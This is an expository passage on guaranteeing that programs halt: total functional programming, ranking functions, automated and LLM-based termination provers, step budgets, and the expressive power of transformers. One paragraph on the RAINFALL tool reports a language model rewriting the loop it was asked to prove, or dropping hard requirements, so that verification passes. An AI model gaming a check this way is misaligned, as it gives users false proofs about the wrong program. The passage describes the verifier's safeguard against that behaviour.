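A language in which every program halts can be far more powerful than LOOP. In functional programming, a program is a set of equations that define functions. Turner proposed a style of functional programming, now usually called total functional programming, in which every program halts. It has three main rules.

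All built-in operations must return a value, even for awkward inputs, so that for instance 0/0 = 0.

Recursion must be structural: a function may call itself only on a part of its input. For example, a function that adds up the numbers in a tree may call itself on the left and right branches. Each branch is smaller than the tree, so the calls eventually reach the leaves and stop. Primitive recursion is the special case where the input is a natural number and its only part is the number before it.

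Turner's remaining rule bans any data type whose values contain functions that take values of that same type. Functions in the language can take other functions as inputs, and applying a function to itself can create an endless loop, as in the previous section. Types normally prevent this, because a function's type differs from the type of its input. Without the rule, a programmer could get around them by defining a type of the banned kind.

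Allowing functions as inputs and outputs makes structural recursion much more powerful. The Ackermann function, for example, is easy to define if recursion on m returns a whole row at a time. Row 0 adds one to its input, and row m + 1 takes n and applies row m to 1 a total of n + 1 times. The recursions on m and n both only count down. Turner cites Gödel's result that System T, which works this way, contains every computable function that is provably total from the usual axioms of arithmetic. The diagonal argument still applies, so System T omits some total computable functions, but proving those total requires stronger axioms.

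The proof assistants Agda, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) use similar restrictions because their proofs are a kind of program, and a definition that called itself forever could pass as a proof of anything. Lean accepts structural recursion without a separate proof that it halts. For other recursive functions, the programmer can prove that some quantity decreases with each recursive call, or can mark the function as `partial`, in which case proofs cannot rely on its definition.

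Some programs, such as operating systems, are supposed to run indefinitely. Turner handles these with a separate kind of data, called codata, which can be infinite. A function may produce an endless stream, but it has to produce the next item before it calls itself again, so each item arrives after finitely many steps. Meeting this requirement can also take extra knowledge. For example, Turner says that rewriting a well-known program that lists the primes requires including a bound on the distance from one prime to the next.

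### Forms that guarantee polynomial time

A designer can also tighten the restriction until it guarantees a reasonable running time. Computer scientists often count a program as fast if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³.

LOOP allows more than this partly because a number with n binary digits can be almost as large as 2^n, and a loop can run that many times. Recursion on notation instead runs one round for each digit. But even one round per digit is not enough of a restriction, because a program that doubles the length of a text in each of n rounds makes it 2^n times as long.

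Alan Cobham solved this in the 1960s by requiring the size of each new function defined by recursion to stay below that of a function already available. *Predicative Recursion, Diagonalization, and Slow-growing Hierarchies of Time-bounded Programs* recounts that Cobham's rules produce exactly the functions computable in polynomial time. But someone has to show that each limit holds.

In 1992 Bellantoni and Cook found a form without explicit limits. They divide a function's inputs into normal and safe ones, and write f(x; a) with the normal inputs before the semicolon. Recursion may go only through the digits of a normal input, and each round's result may enter the next round only as a safe input. A function can do little with a safe input except test or remove its last digit or add another digit.

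The rules allow the function join(y; a), which adds the digits of y to the end of a, one per round, so join(101; 11) = 11101. Doubling a text in every round would require join(r; r), where r is the result of the previous round, but the rules forbid putting r in the normal position. Each round can therefore lengthen the result by only a limited amount, and the functions whose inputs are all normal are exactly the polynomial-time functions.

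Wirz (1999) extended the method to more than two kinds of input, which gives larger classes of primitive recursive functions that include faster-growing ones. A designer can therefore choose how much growth to allow.

A polynomial time bound is a much better guarantee than halting alone, but the exponent can still be too large for the program to be practical. A program that takes n^100 steps runs in polynomial time but needs 10^100 steps for an input of ten characters. The restricted form can also express every polynomial-time function but excludes some fast programs, so a programmer may have to rewrite a good program before the checker accepts it.

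### How much the restriction costs in practice

Turner estimates that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write are already structural, and he conjectures that programmers can rewrite the rest without slowing them significantly. In one of his examples, Quicksort splits a list into smaller and larger items and sorts each group. These groups are new lists, so the recursion is not structural. Treesort instead puts the items into a tree and works through its branches, and each version of Quicksort has a corresponding version of Treesort that makes the same comparisons. In another example, a fast method for computing powers halves the exponent at each call, which the rules do not allow. A programmer can instead pass the exponent as a list of binary digits and remove one at a time.

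The 80% figure is Turner's impression, though, and he reports no count to support it. He also admits that Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which is Harper's main example against the approach, is hard to write naturally in this style. The algorithm subtracts the smaller number from the larger until one of them is 0. From 18 and 12 it goes to 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6, so the answer is 6. The sum of the two numbers falls with each subtraction, which proves that the algorithm halts, but System T has only loops that count down by one.

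Turner mentions a general remedy, which he calls a sledgehammer. The programmer adds an extra input, sets it to an upper bound on the number of rounds, and counts it down. For 18 and 12 the bound could be their sum, 30, though three rounds are enough. Harper objects that such hidden timers make programs slower than necessary. His objection seems weaker for languages with an instruction to leave the loop early, which would remove the 27 idle rounds, but the program must still compute the bound and keep the count.

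Losing these functions matters little in practice, since hardly any practical program exceeds every primitive recursive time bound. The restriction is a bigger problem when nobody knows a bound. Harper gives the example of the halving-and-tripling program. If it always halts, he expects the proof to be complicated, and in a language like System T the program would have to include that proof. A programmer can add an arbitrary counter instead, but then the program may stop before it has an answer.

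Harper also shares matklad's objection about waiting time. Someone who has to guarantee a deadline gains little from System T and more from a form like Bellantoni and Cook's. Turner's stronger arguments are about reasoning. He argues that if every expression has a value, ordinary algebra and induction apply directly to programs, and the order of evaluation cannot change the result.

Harper prefers to keep the proof that a program halts out of the running code. In Nuprl, a proof assistant he helped develop, programmers write in a general language and prove halting separately. The proof may be long, but it does not slow the program down.

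## Proving that one program halts, or stopping it at a limit

Language models usually write programs in general-purpose languages such as Python or C, which do not guarantee that a program halts. To get a guarantee, whoever runs the code can look for a proof that the particular program halts, or run it with a counter that stops it after a set number of steps.

### Ranking functions

Most such proofs use a ranking function, a quantity computed from the program's variables that falls in every round of a loop and cannot fall forever. Turing described the idea in a 1949 talk on checking programs. A whole number that never drops below 0 works, because it can fall at most as many times as its starting value. A fraction can keep falling without reaching 0, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, but it works if every round lowers it by at least some fixed amount.

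For Euclid's algorithm, the repeated subtraction from the previous section, the sum of the two numbers is a ranking function. Starting from 18 and 12, the sum goes 30, 18, 12, 6. This works for every pair of positive starting numbers. The sum never becomes negative, because subtracting the smaller number from the larger leaves at least 0. It also falls by at least 1 each round, because neither number is 0 while the loop is running.

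The first of these facts is an invariant, meaning that it stays true throughout the loop, and the proof fails without it. If the algorithm starts with 5 and −3, it subtracts −3 from 5 to get 8, then 11, then 14, and never stops.

The sum's starting value is also an upper bound on the number of rounds the loop can run. With starting values of 1,000,000 and 1, the bound is 1,000,001 rounds, and the loop needs a million.

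### A loop that needs a pair

Some loops have no simple ranking function of this kind. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give this example, in which x and y can start as any whole numbers:

```
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

If y starts below 0, x grows at first. But y rises by one each round, and once y is positive, x falls faster and faster until the loop ends.

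No formula of the form ax + by + c is a ranking function here. One round lowers its value by ay − b, which would have to be positive for every y. If a is not 0, some large positive or negative y makes ay − b negative. If a is 0, then b must be negative, and the formula drops below any limit as y grows.

A pair of quantities works instead. The first is 1 − y while y is 0 or less, and 0 after that. The second is x. We compare pairs as a dictionary compares words, so the second quantity matters only when the first is equal. Starting from x = 5 and y = −2, the pairs at the beginning of each round are

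(3, 5), (2, 7), (1, 8), (0, 8), (0, 7), (0, 5), (0, 2).

Each pair comes before the previous one in this order, even when x rises. The first quantity can fall only finitely many times, and the second falls whenever the first stays the same. The Ackermann function halts for the same reason.

A pair proves less than a single whole number because its starting value doesn't limit the number of rounds. With x = 1 and y = −1,000, the pair starts at (1001, 1), but x rises to 500,501 before it falls, and the loop takes 2,002 rounds. Anyone who needs a deadline has to work out how far the pair's second quantity can rise.

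### How provers search for ranking functions

An automatic prover usually starts from a template, a formula with unknown coefficients such as ax + by + c. To be a ranking function, the formula must have a value of at least 0 in every state that allows another round, and that round must lower the value by at least 1. This condition covers infinitely many states, but if the loop's test and updates are linear, Farkas' lemma turns it into a finite list of constraints on a, b and c. A solver then finds values that satisfy these constraints or shows that there are none.

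When a template fails, the prover can try a richer one, such as a pair, a longer list of quantities, or a formula that differs between regions of states. UAutomizer, a prover from the University of Freiburg, analyses a program's cycles and keeps looking for ones that its proof does not yet cover. *ReFuncTion* (Moussaoui Remil and Urban, 2026) describes a tool that can also infer conditions on the input under which a program halts. For Euclid's algorithm, a suitable condition would be that both numbers start positive.

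For every deterministic program that halts, the number of rounds it still has to run is a ranking function. But computing that number means running the program, so it does not help with a proof. A prover needs a formula simple enough to check, and no prover can find one for every program that halts on all inputs.

Suppose a prover never made a mistake and could prove that every program that always halts does so. Running it on all programs, giving each a little time in turn, would list exactly the programs that always halt. The diagonal argument in the previous section rules out such a list. A stronger prover may prove halting for programs that a weaker one misses, but it will miss others.

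In practice provers fail much earlier, when their templates do not fit or their time runs out. SV-COMP, a yearly contest for verification tools, has a category for proving whether C programs halt. In 2026 the category had 2,146 programs, of which 1,346 halt on every input. PROTON came first with 3,368 of a possible 3,734 points, ahead of UAutomizer with 2,616 and AProVE with 2,077 (SV-COMP, 2026).

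These scores count correct verdicts, which may come without a checked proof. Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* that the contest supported proofs of halting only as a demonstration. Sultan and colleagues write that an earlier version of PROTON first looked for endless runs, then fell back on "high-confidence" checks that the program halts. A person who has to sign a guarantee should ask for the ranking function, even though high confidence may be enough to win a contest.

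Provers also have bugs. *termCOMP '26* (Frohn, 2026) reports a faulty proof by AProVE at a separate termination contest in July 2026, so it is worth checking proofs with a second, independent program.

### Neural ranking functions

Checking a proposed ranking function is much easier than finding one. An unreliable method can therefore do the finding, as long as a reliable one does the checking. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, used small neural networks for the first part. One of their examples is this loop, where `||` means "or":

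```
while (x < y || x < z) {
    x++;
}
```

The loop raises x by one until it has reached both y and z. The function max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0) is a ranking function for this loop because it falls in each round and is never negative. Neither −x nor y + z − x works, because −x has no lower limit and y + z − x can be negative from the start. The operation max(…, 0), which replaces negative numbers with 0, is called ReLU and is a standard part of neural networks, so a network with two hidden neurons can compute the ranking function exactly.

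The tool first runs the program on random inputs and records the variables each time a round begins. For example, in a run that starts with x = 5, y = −3 and z = 10, it records x rising from 5 to 10 while y and z stay the same.

It then trains the network on pairs of consecutive records. If the network outputs f for one record and f′ for the next, the penalty is max(f′ − f + 1, 0), which is zero only if the output falls by at least 1. The output cannot go below 0, regardless of training, because the last layer adds up ReLU values with fixed, non-negative weights. In the example run, a network that has learned the function above outputs 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.

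This shows only that the output falls on the recorded runs. In the last step, a solver checks the network against the loop for all values of the variables. Here it must show that whenever x is less than y or less than z, raising x by 1 lowers the output by at least 1. This is true because at least one of the two terms is positive and falls by 1, and neither term rises.

The guarantee comes entirely from this last check, so bad training cannot produce a false proof. If the random inputs missed an important case or training stopped too soon, the network fails the check and the tool reports that it could not determine whether the program halts.

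The check can still give the wrong answer if the formula given to the solver does not match the program. Li and colleagues, for example, treat whole numbers as unlimited in their example and leave overflow to a separate analysis. The loop `while (x <= y) x++` halts if numbers can be any size. In Java, it never ends if y is 2,147,483,647, the largest ordinary integer, because adding one to that value gives a negative number.

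Giacobbe and colleagues tested their tool, νTerm, on 124 Java programs that halt, none with more than two nested loops. They took 110 from existing collections and wrote the other 14. Each tool had 60 seconds per program, and νTerm used seven hidden neurons. The table gives the number of programs each tool proved to halt, with νTerm's figures averaged over five runs.

| Tool | 110 existing programs | 14 new programs |
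|---|---|---|
| νTerm | 84.2 | 13 |
| AProVE | 98 | 3 |
| Ultimate (which includes UAutomizer) | 95 | 1 |
| DynamiTe | 77 | 7 |

νTerm proved 78.4% of all 124 programs, close to AProVE's result, but the 14 new programs raise this figure. They all have nonlinear conditions, conditions joined by "or", or both, which the researchers expected to suit their method. On the existing programs νTerm was clearly behind the two leading tools. The new programs do show that it can handle some loops that defeat the others, such as one that raises a and b by one in each round while a² ≤ m or b² ≤ n.

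Its failures have several causes. The loop `while (x > 0) x = -2*x + 10` runs for more than one round only if x starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so random inputs provide little to learn from. Another program needs a ranking function that depends on whether a number is even or odd, which these networks cannot express. In a third program, two variables i and j are always equal when a round begins, and the loop tests i. The network may learn 100 − j, which is a correct ranking function, but the solver rejects it without the added fact that i = j.

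*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to hardware designs. Circuits are supposed to run indefinitely, so the network's output has to fall only when a monitor enters one of certain marked states, and it must not rise at any other step. A run that broke the specification would have to enter marked states infinitely often, so the proof rules it out. When the solver finds a case where the network fails, the tool can use it for further training. On 194 standard problems, with any time limit below five hours, the method completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial tool.

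### Language models as provers

A language model can judge whether a program halts without running it or analysing it formally. Sultan and colleagues compared several models from 2024 and 2025 with the top tools on the SV-COMP 2025 programs. In the first column of scores below, any disagreement among ten answers counts as "unknown". The second column uses a single answer. The maximum score was 4,079 points.

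| Model or tool | Ten answers | One answer |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON | – | 3,685 |
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 3,211 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 2,737 |
| UAutomizer | – | 3,334 |
| CWM | 3,129 | 1,491 |
| AProVE | – | 2,219 |
| GPT-4o | 546 | −5,145 |

The comparison is only approximate because the models did not take part in the contest itself and used different computing resources from the tools. The instructions asked for evidence only when a model thought that a program could run forever. Someone about to run a program would have no proof of a "halts" answer, which is the one they most need to rely on. GPT-5 did well on simple loops but failed on 15% of a group of programs with several threads (parts that run at the same time).

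Sultan and colleagues also asked models to describe exactly which inputs make a program run forever, for example "x is negative and y is 0". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a correct condition on its first attempt 87% of the time for 40 short programs, and 77% of the time for 40 harder ones involving products and squares. A filter could use a correct condition to reject the inputs that make the program run forever. But some of the wrong answers on the harder programs covered only part of those inputs, and a filter based on one would let the rest through.

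Li and colleagues instead had the model propose a ranking function and a verifier check it. Their system, RAINFALL, marks four places in and around a loop. The model fills them with code that calculates the ranking function before and after each iteration, and with assertions that its value falls and that the loop ends once the value is negative. The verifier, UAutomizer, then tries to prove these assertions for every possible run. If it fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, with at most six attempts in total.

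The system has to check that the model has not changed the program. In one illustration, based on the loop that needs a pair, the model replaces `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`. Since `x` is a valid ranking function for the altered loop, the proof would be correct but would apply to the wrong program. RAINFALL therefore first compares the model's code with the original. It also checks that the model's statements include everything a ranking function needs, because a model can pass an easy test by leaving out the requirements that are hard to prove.

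With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved that 333 of 358 C programs halt, 302 of them on the first attempt. PROTON proved 311 and UAutomizer 283. RAINFALL and PROTON together proved 346. In one of the two collections of test programs, RAINFALL failed on nine programs. For three of these, the model had found a correct ranking function, but UAutomizer exceeded its one-minute limit.

All 358 programs halt, and each has a single loop, so the success rate on ordinary code may be lower. The model may also have seen some of the programs in training. That would make 93% too optimistic for new programs, but it would not invalidate any of the proofs.

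### Step budgets

Without a limit, RAINFALL might keep making attempts forever on a program that does not halt. Li and colleagues allowed it at most six attempts and 30 minutes per program, after which it returns "unknown".

A step budget limits a run with a counter that starts at some number N and goes down by one before each step. If the counter reaches 0 before the program finishes, the run stops with the message "out of budget". This makes any program total, since every run ends within N steps and returns either an answer or the message. The remaining budget is in effect a ranking function, and adding it requires no understanding of the program.

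The program must not be able to reset the counter, and every step must itself finish. The counter only needs to count each loop iteration and function call, not every machine instruction, because the code between them cannot repeat.

The program with a budget behaves differently from the original on any input for which the budget runs out. Suppose Euclid's algorithm starts with 1,000,000 and 1 and has a budget of 1,000 rounds. The right answer is 1, but the run stops at 999,000 and 1, and if the calling software takes the larger number as the answer, it gets 999,000. The message that the budget ran out therefore has to differ from every possible answer, and the calling software has to check for it.

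The message also doesn't show whether the program would have halted with more time. One response is to rerun the program, doubling the budget each time. This eventually finds the answer if the program halts, but doubling without a limit brings back the unbounded search that the budget was meant to prevent, so the number of attempts also needs a limit.

Under a step limit, a deterministic program given the same input always gets equally far, while under a time limit it may finish on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. A time limit is still the better choice when the guarantee is about a deadline, because steps can vary greatly in how long they take.

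### Checking before the run: eBPF

eBPF lets people load small programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic or record what the machine is doing. An endless loop in the kernel could freeze the whole computer, so a verifier checks each program first, and the kernel loads only programs that pass.

Until 2019 the verifier rejected every program that jumped back to an earlier instruction, which ruled out loops. It now accepts a loop that it can follow to the end. The verifier works through the program instruction by instruction, tracking the range of values each variable could have. When a test could be either true or false, it explores both branches. If it has processed a million instructions without finishing, it rejects the program.

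A loop over data of unknown length usually needs an explicit cap, such as 100 iterations, to pass the verifier. The verifier rejects some programs that would halt, because they have too many iterations or branches for it to follow. It stops after checking a million instructions, which is safe because the kernel then refuses to load the program.

A program can pass the verifier and still take a long time to run. Since 2022, eBPF programs have been able to call a built-in loop that runs up to about 8 million rounds, and the verifier does not have to follow each one. Nesting two of these loops allows about 7 × 10^13 rounds, which would take almost 20 hours at a billion rounds a second. LOOP programs can also run for a very long time before they halt.

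### Metering during the run: Ethereum gas

Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a shared record of payments and run programs, called contracts, that anyone can submit. The contract language allows unrestricted jumps, and the network does not check beforehand whether a contract halts. Instead, it charges for each instruction in a unit called gas. An addition costs 3 units, and storing a new value permanently costs about 20,000. Whoever starts a run sets its gas limit and pays for the gas it uses.

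The shortest endless loop in this language has three instructions, which use 1, 3 and 8 units. With a limit of 100,000 units, of which 21,000 cover a basic fee, the loop stops after 6,583 rounds.

A run that stops halfway could take money from one account without adding it to another, so Ethereum undoes all the changes a run made if its gas runs out. The sender still pays for the gas. Ethereum can undo the changes because they are all in a record that the network controls, whereas other software may be unable to undo some of its actions, such as sending an email.

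A budget can also cut off a program that would have halted on its own. In 2016 about 1,100 ether became stuck in GovernMental, a contract that ran a pyramid scheme. Before paying out, the contract had to clear its list of participants, which had grown so long that clearing it needed more gas than the network allowed in one transaction. The loop that cleared the list would have ended if it had enough gas, but every attempt ran out.

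### Choosing between the three

Someone who runs code from a language model can use a proof and a budget together. The ranking function in the proof may show how large the budget has to be. For Euclid's algorithm on positive numbers a and b, a budget of a + b rounds never cuts off an answer. If no prover finds a proof, a budget still guarantees that the run stops, but its size is a guess.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it rejects | What it costs |
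|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted form | Every program in the language halts, though perhaps far too late | Programs that do not fit the form, including some that always halt | Rewriting, and sometimes longer or slower programs |
| Proof for one program | The program halts on every input that meets the proof's assumptions, sometimes with a step bound | Programs for which nobody finds a proof, including some that always halt | Search and checking before the run, but nothing during it |
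| Step budget | Every run stops within the limit, perhaps without an answer | No programs, but it cuts off any run that needs more steps | Counting during the run, and lost answers or unfinished work when the budget runs out |

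## Carrying the restriction over to neural networks

A neural network with a fixed number of layers is a restricted kind of program, although its designers chose that form for reasons other than guaranteeing that it halts. A forward pass contains no unbounded search, so it halts for the same reason a LOOP program does, and anyone can count its steps before it runs.

### Counting the operations

The ranking function from the previous section, max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0), can be written as a network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each hidden neuron multiplies the three inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result with 0. That takes 3 multiplications, 3 additions and 1 comparison. The output neuron takes 2 multiplications and 2 additions. The whole network therefore takes 2 · 7 + 4 = 18 operations,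 whatever the inputs are.

A LOOP program could run any such network with three nested loops, over the layers, the neurons in each layer and the inputs of each neuron. The designers fix how many there are of each, so a programmer could even write out the 18 operations without a loop. Each operation also finishes quickly, because the numbers it uses have a fixed size, usually 16 or 32 bits.

Most current language models use the transformer, a design that accepts texts of different lengths, so the number of computing steps depends on the number of tokens, n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the standard definition. The network first turns each token into a list of d numbers. Each layer then updates these lists in two stages.

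The first stage, attention, brings in information from other positions in the text. The layer multiplies each token's list by three tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of positions by multiplying one's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. In a language model, the layer pairs each position only with itself and earlier positions. A function called softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to average the values. A fourth table of weights then transforms the average. In the usual design, the four tables take 4d² multiplications per token, and each of the n(n + 1)/2 pairs takes 2d.

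The second stage runs a small network on each position separately. Its hidden layer often has 4d neurons, which makes 8d² multiplications per token. For L layers, the total is

L · (12d²n + dn(n + 1)).

Softmax and the other steps add smaller amounts, and choosing the next token adds d multiplications for each token in the vocabulary. With 40 layers and d = 5,000, a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^13 multiplications, and a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 3.2 × 10^15. The second text is 100 times as long but takes about 260 times as many multiplications, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length.

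This is a useful step bound. It takes a moment to work out, it holds for every text of the given length, and it grows only as n². If the designers also limit the length, the bound is one number for all inputs. (Networks that repeat a block of layers until some condition holds need a separate argument, which the next section gives.)

### What a fixed depth excludes

LOOP can express almost every function that comes up in practice, but a single forward pass can express far fewer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) identified this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by comparing transformers with circuits.

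A circuit consists of gates that each take some bits and output one bit, with no wire leading back to an earlier gate. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path through it. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each length. A problem is in the class TC0 if a family of threshold circuits solves it with the same depth for every input length and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with that length. Merrill and Sabharwal also require that a program with very little memory can print the circuit for any given length. Without this rule, a family could have answers to uncomputable questions built into its wiring.

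They assume that, for a text with n positions, each number in the transformer has at most a constant times log n bits, which is about enough to record a position. Every operation in a layer, including an average over n positions, then fits into a threshold circuit of fixed depth. A fixed number of layers still gives a fixed depth. Any yes-or-no question that such a transformer answers correctly at every length in one forward pass is therefore in TC0.

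TC0 includes some substantial problems, such as multiplying two long numbers, but it probably does not include following a ball hidden under one of five cups through n swaps. A person would follow the swaps one at a time. Many workers could finish faster by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds grows with n, so a network with a fixed number of layers that used this method would fail beyond some number of swaps.

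No proof rules out a cleverer method. The claim about the cups rests on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, as do the other exclusions that Merrill and Sabharwal list, such as solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a given grammar produces a given sentence. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 might even equal the class of all polynomial-time problems.

The result also concerns only sufficiently long inputs. A large enough network can handle any fixed number of swaps, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their theorem does not rule out good performance on short problems. But real transformers do not gain precision as texts get longer. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer with a fixed number of bits per number falls into an even smaller class, which does not contain a majority vote among n inputs.

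### Feeding the output back

Merrill and Sabharwal exclude one case from their theorem, where the network's output becomes part of its next input. Language models generate text this way, which removes the limit.

The first proof of this kind concerned recurrent networks, which keep a list of numbers called the hidden state and compute a new state from the old one at each step. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1992, and more fully in 1995, that such a network can simulate any Turing machine. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) reports that one network with 886 hidden neurons is enough, taking one step for each step of the machine.

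The method stores a whole tape in two numbers, one for the part to the left of the reading head and one for the part to the right. Going outwards from the head, the network writes each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3, in base 4. The symbols 1, 0, 1 become

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

To read the first symbol, the network computes 4 · 55/64 − 2 = 1.4375 and clips it to between 0 and 1, which gives 1. To remove that symbol, it computes 4 · 55/64 − 3 = 7/16, which is the code for 0, 1. To add a symbol, it divides by 4 and adds 1/4 or 3/4. A neuron can do these operations because they only require multiplying by constants, adding and clipping.

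The proof needs exact fractions of any length. Each tape cell uses two bits, so a common 32-bit number, with 24 significant bits, can hold only about twelve cells. The network must also be able to keep running after it has read its input, for as long as the machine does.

Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved a similar theorem for transformers in *Attention is Turing complete* (2021). A transformer cannot overwrite its earlier text, so it simulates a Turing machine by outputting a token for each step that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, it adds up the moves to get the head's position, finds the latest earlier step at which the head was there, and reads the symbol written at that step.

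*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) describes that theorem as assuming unlimited precision and hard attention, in which a position takes information only from the positions with the highest score. The construction in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) needs much less precision, a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Because attention computes averages and not sums, the network cannot read the head's position directly from the log. If the head is at cell 3 after 10 steps, the average move is 0.3, but if it is there again after 20 steps, the average is 0.15. The network therefore pairs each average with 1 divided by the number of steps. The pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05) point in the same direction, so comparing directions shows that the cell is the same.

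### How much each extra token adds

A model's chain of thought consists of the tokens it generates before its answer. Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer's power depends on the number of these tokens. If the number grows only as log n, the transformer gains little and can solve only problems that need at most a logarithmic amount of memory. If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can solve the cup problem at any length by writing down the ball's position after each swap and using it to work out the next one. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers solve exactly the problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time.

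These results on what transformers can compute assume hard attention and small changes to the standard design, but the limits on what they can compute hold without those changes. A Turing machine can simulate t tokens of a transformer's reasoning on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps, so a cap on tokens also caps the total computation.

Le and colleagues proved that any such cap rules out some problems that a slightly higher cap would allow. If r(n) is a reasonable limit and at least as large as n, some problem can be solved with r(n)^1.01 tokens but not with any constant multiple of r(n). Comparing transformers with Turing machines in both directions gives only a rough version of this result, in which the larger limit is the ninth power of the smaller one. To sharpen it, they add meaningless tokens to the input, which raises n without changing the problem. If transformers could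 solve the same problems with r and r^1.01 tokens, this padding would show the same for r^1.01 and r^1.02, and repeating the step would eventually contradict the rough version.

Other recent work has made the assumptions more realistic. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) kept both the precision and the number of weights fixed and let only the context window grow. The window is the most recent tokens, which the next token depends on. It has to be about as long as the simulated machine's memory, s, and the simulation takes about s tokens per machine step. In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), they cut this to s^c tokens per step, where c can be as small as one likes if the network is large enough.

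Real transformers use softmax, which never ignores any position completely. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved the theorem for softmax with one network for all input lengths. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, point out that this construction needs an exponential number of tokens and a precision that grows in proportion to the machine's running time. Their own construction also uses softmax and rounds its numbers as real models do. Its network size grows only logarithmically with the length of the run, and they estimate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

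| Result | Bits per number | Text or state it uses | Steps to simulate t machine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | Unlimited | A hidden state of fixed length | t |
| Pérez and colleagues | Unlimited | All text so far | About t |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Logarithm of the text's length | All text so far | About t |
| Li and Wang | Fixed | A window as long as the machine's memory, s | About t · s |
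| Jiang and colleagues | Proportional to t | All text so far | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Nearly fixed, but layers and width grow with log t | All text so far | About t |

In every row, the precision, the network or the amount of text it can use has to grow with the computation.

### Undecidable questions about recurrent language models

Once a network can simulate any Turing machine, the halting problem applies to it. Chen and colleagues worked out the consequences for recurrent language models with one layer of ReLU neurons and exact fractions as weights.

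A language model is tight if it gives total probability 1 to finite texts. Some language models aren't tight. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a coin whose first toss is heads or tails with equal probability. After heads, the sequence continues with heads forever. After tails, it either continues with another tails or ends, again with equal probability. Half of the total probability therefore goes to the endless sequence of heads, so the model isn't tight.

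Chen and colleagues proved that no procedure can determine for every network of their type whether it is tight. For any Turing machine M, they construct a network that simulates M while generating a text of one repeated letter. While M runs, the probability of the end token falls quickly, from 12% to 1.8% to 0.25% and so on. If M never halts, finite texts receive less than 15% of the total probability. If M halts after T steps, the end token's score starts to rise. After about 3T steps, ending becomes more likely than continuing, and its probability then approaches 1. The network is therefore tight exactly when M halts.

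Similar constructions show that no procedure can always tell whether two of these networks give every text the same probability, or whether a network with fewer neurons could give the same probabilities as a given one. There is also no procedure that can always tell whether at least one text has a probability above a given number c.

A program can answer this last question if the network is already known to be tight. It goes through all finite texts, adding up their probabilities, until it finds a text with probability above c or the total exceeds 1 − c. In the second case, no remaining text can have a probability above c. The code sets no limit on the search, but the search always ends. It may take extremely long, because the length of the most probable text can exceed any limit that a program could compute from the network's size.

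Training does not remove the problem. Chen and colleagues describe a two-layer network that is not tight but is already at a local optimum for its training data, so further training would not change it. Their theorems do not rule out proving that a particular network is tight.

### Generation as an unbounded search

Kleene's normal form theorem puts a single unbounded search around parts that always halt, and a language model has the same structure. Suppose the generation loop always picks the most probable token. For a model with weights w and a prompt x, let E(w, x, y) be true if the yth generated token is the end token. Testing this takes at most y forward passes, and each of them has a known step bound. The length of the output is then

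μy E(w, x, y),

the smallest y for which the condition holds. The weights take the place of the program code e in Kleene's formula, and reading off the first y tokens takes the place of U. If the end token never comes, the expression has no value and the loop runs forever.

The same division appears in definitions of chain of thought. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that their definitions require the number of generated tokens to be fixed in advance, as a function of the input's length. Getting the full power of Turing machines requires dropping that requirement and letting the computation run until a special token appears, which may never happen.

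A limit of N tokens makes the search bounded again. If N is at most polynomial in the prompt's length, the system halts in polynomial time.

### The reply from finite hardware

One objection is that every real computer is finite, so the theorems about Turing machines do not apply. Cui, Wei and He (2026) make a careful version of this objection in *Position*. Most proofs that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning able to compute whatever a Turing machine can, let the context window or the precision grow with the length of the input or the run. Cui, Wei and He argue that such proofs describe a series of different models, one for each length, whereas a company deploys a single model with a fixed window and precision.

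A fixed window makes halting decidable in principle. Suppose the loop always picks the most probable token, and each token depends only on the 1,000 tokens before it. If the same 1,000 tokens fill the window a second time, the text will repeat forever. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible windows. A run that has not ended after 10^5,000 tokens will therefore never end.

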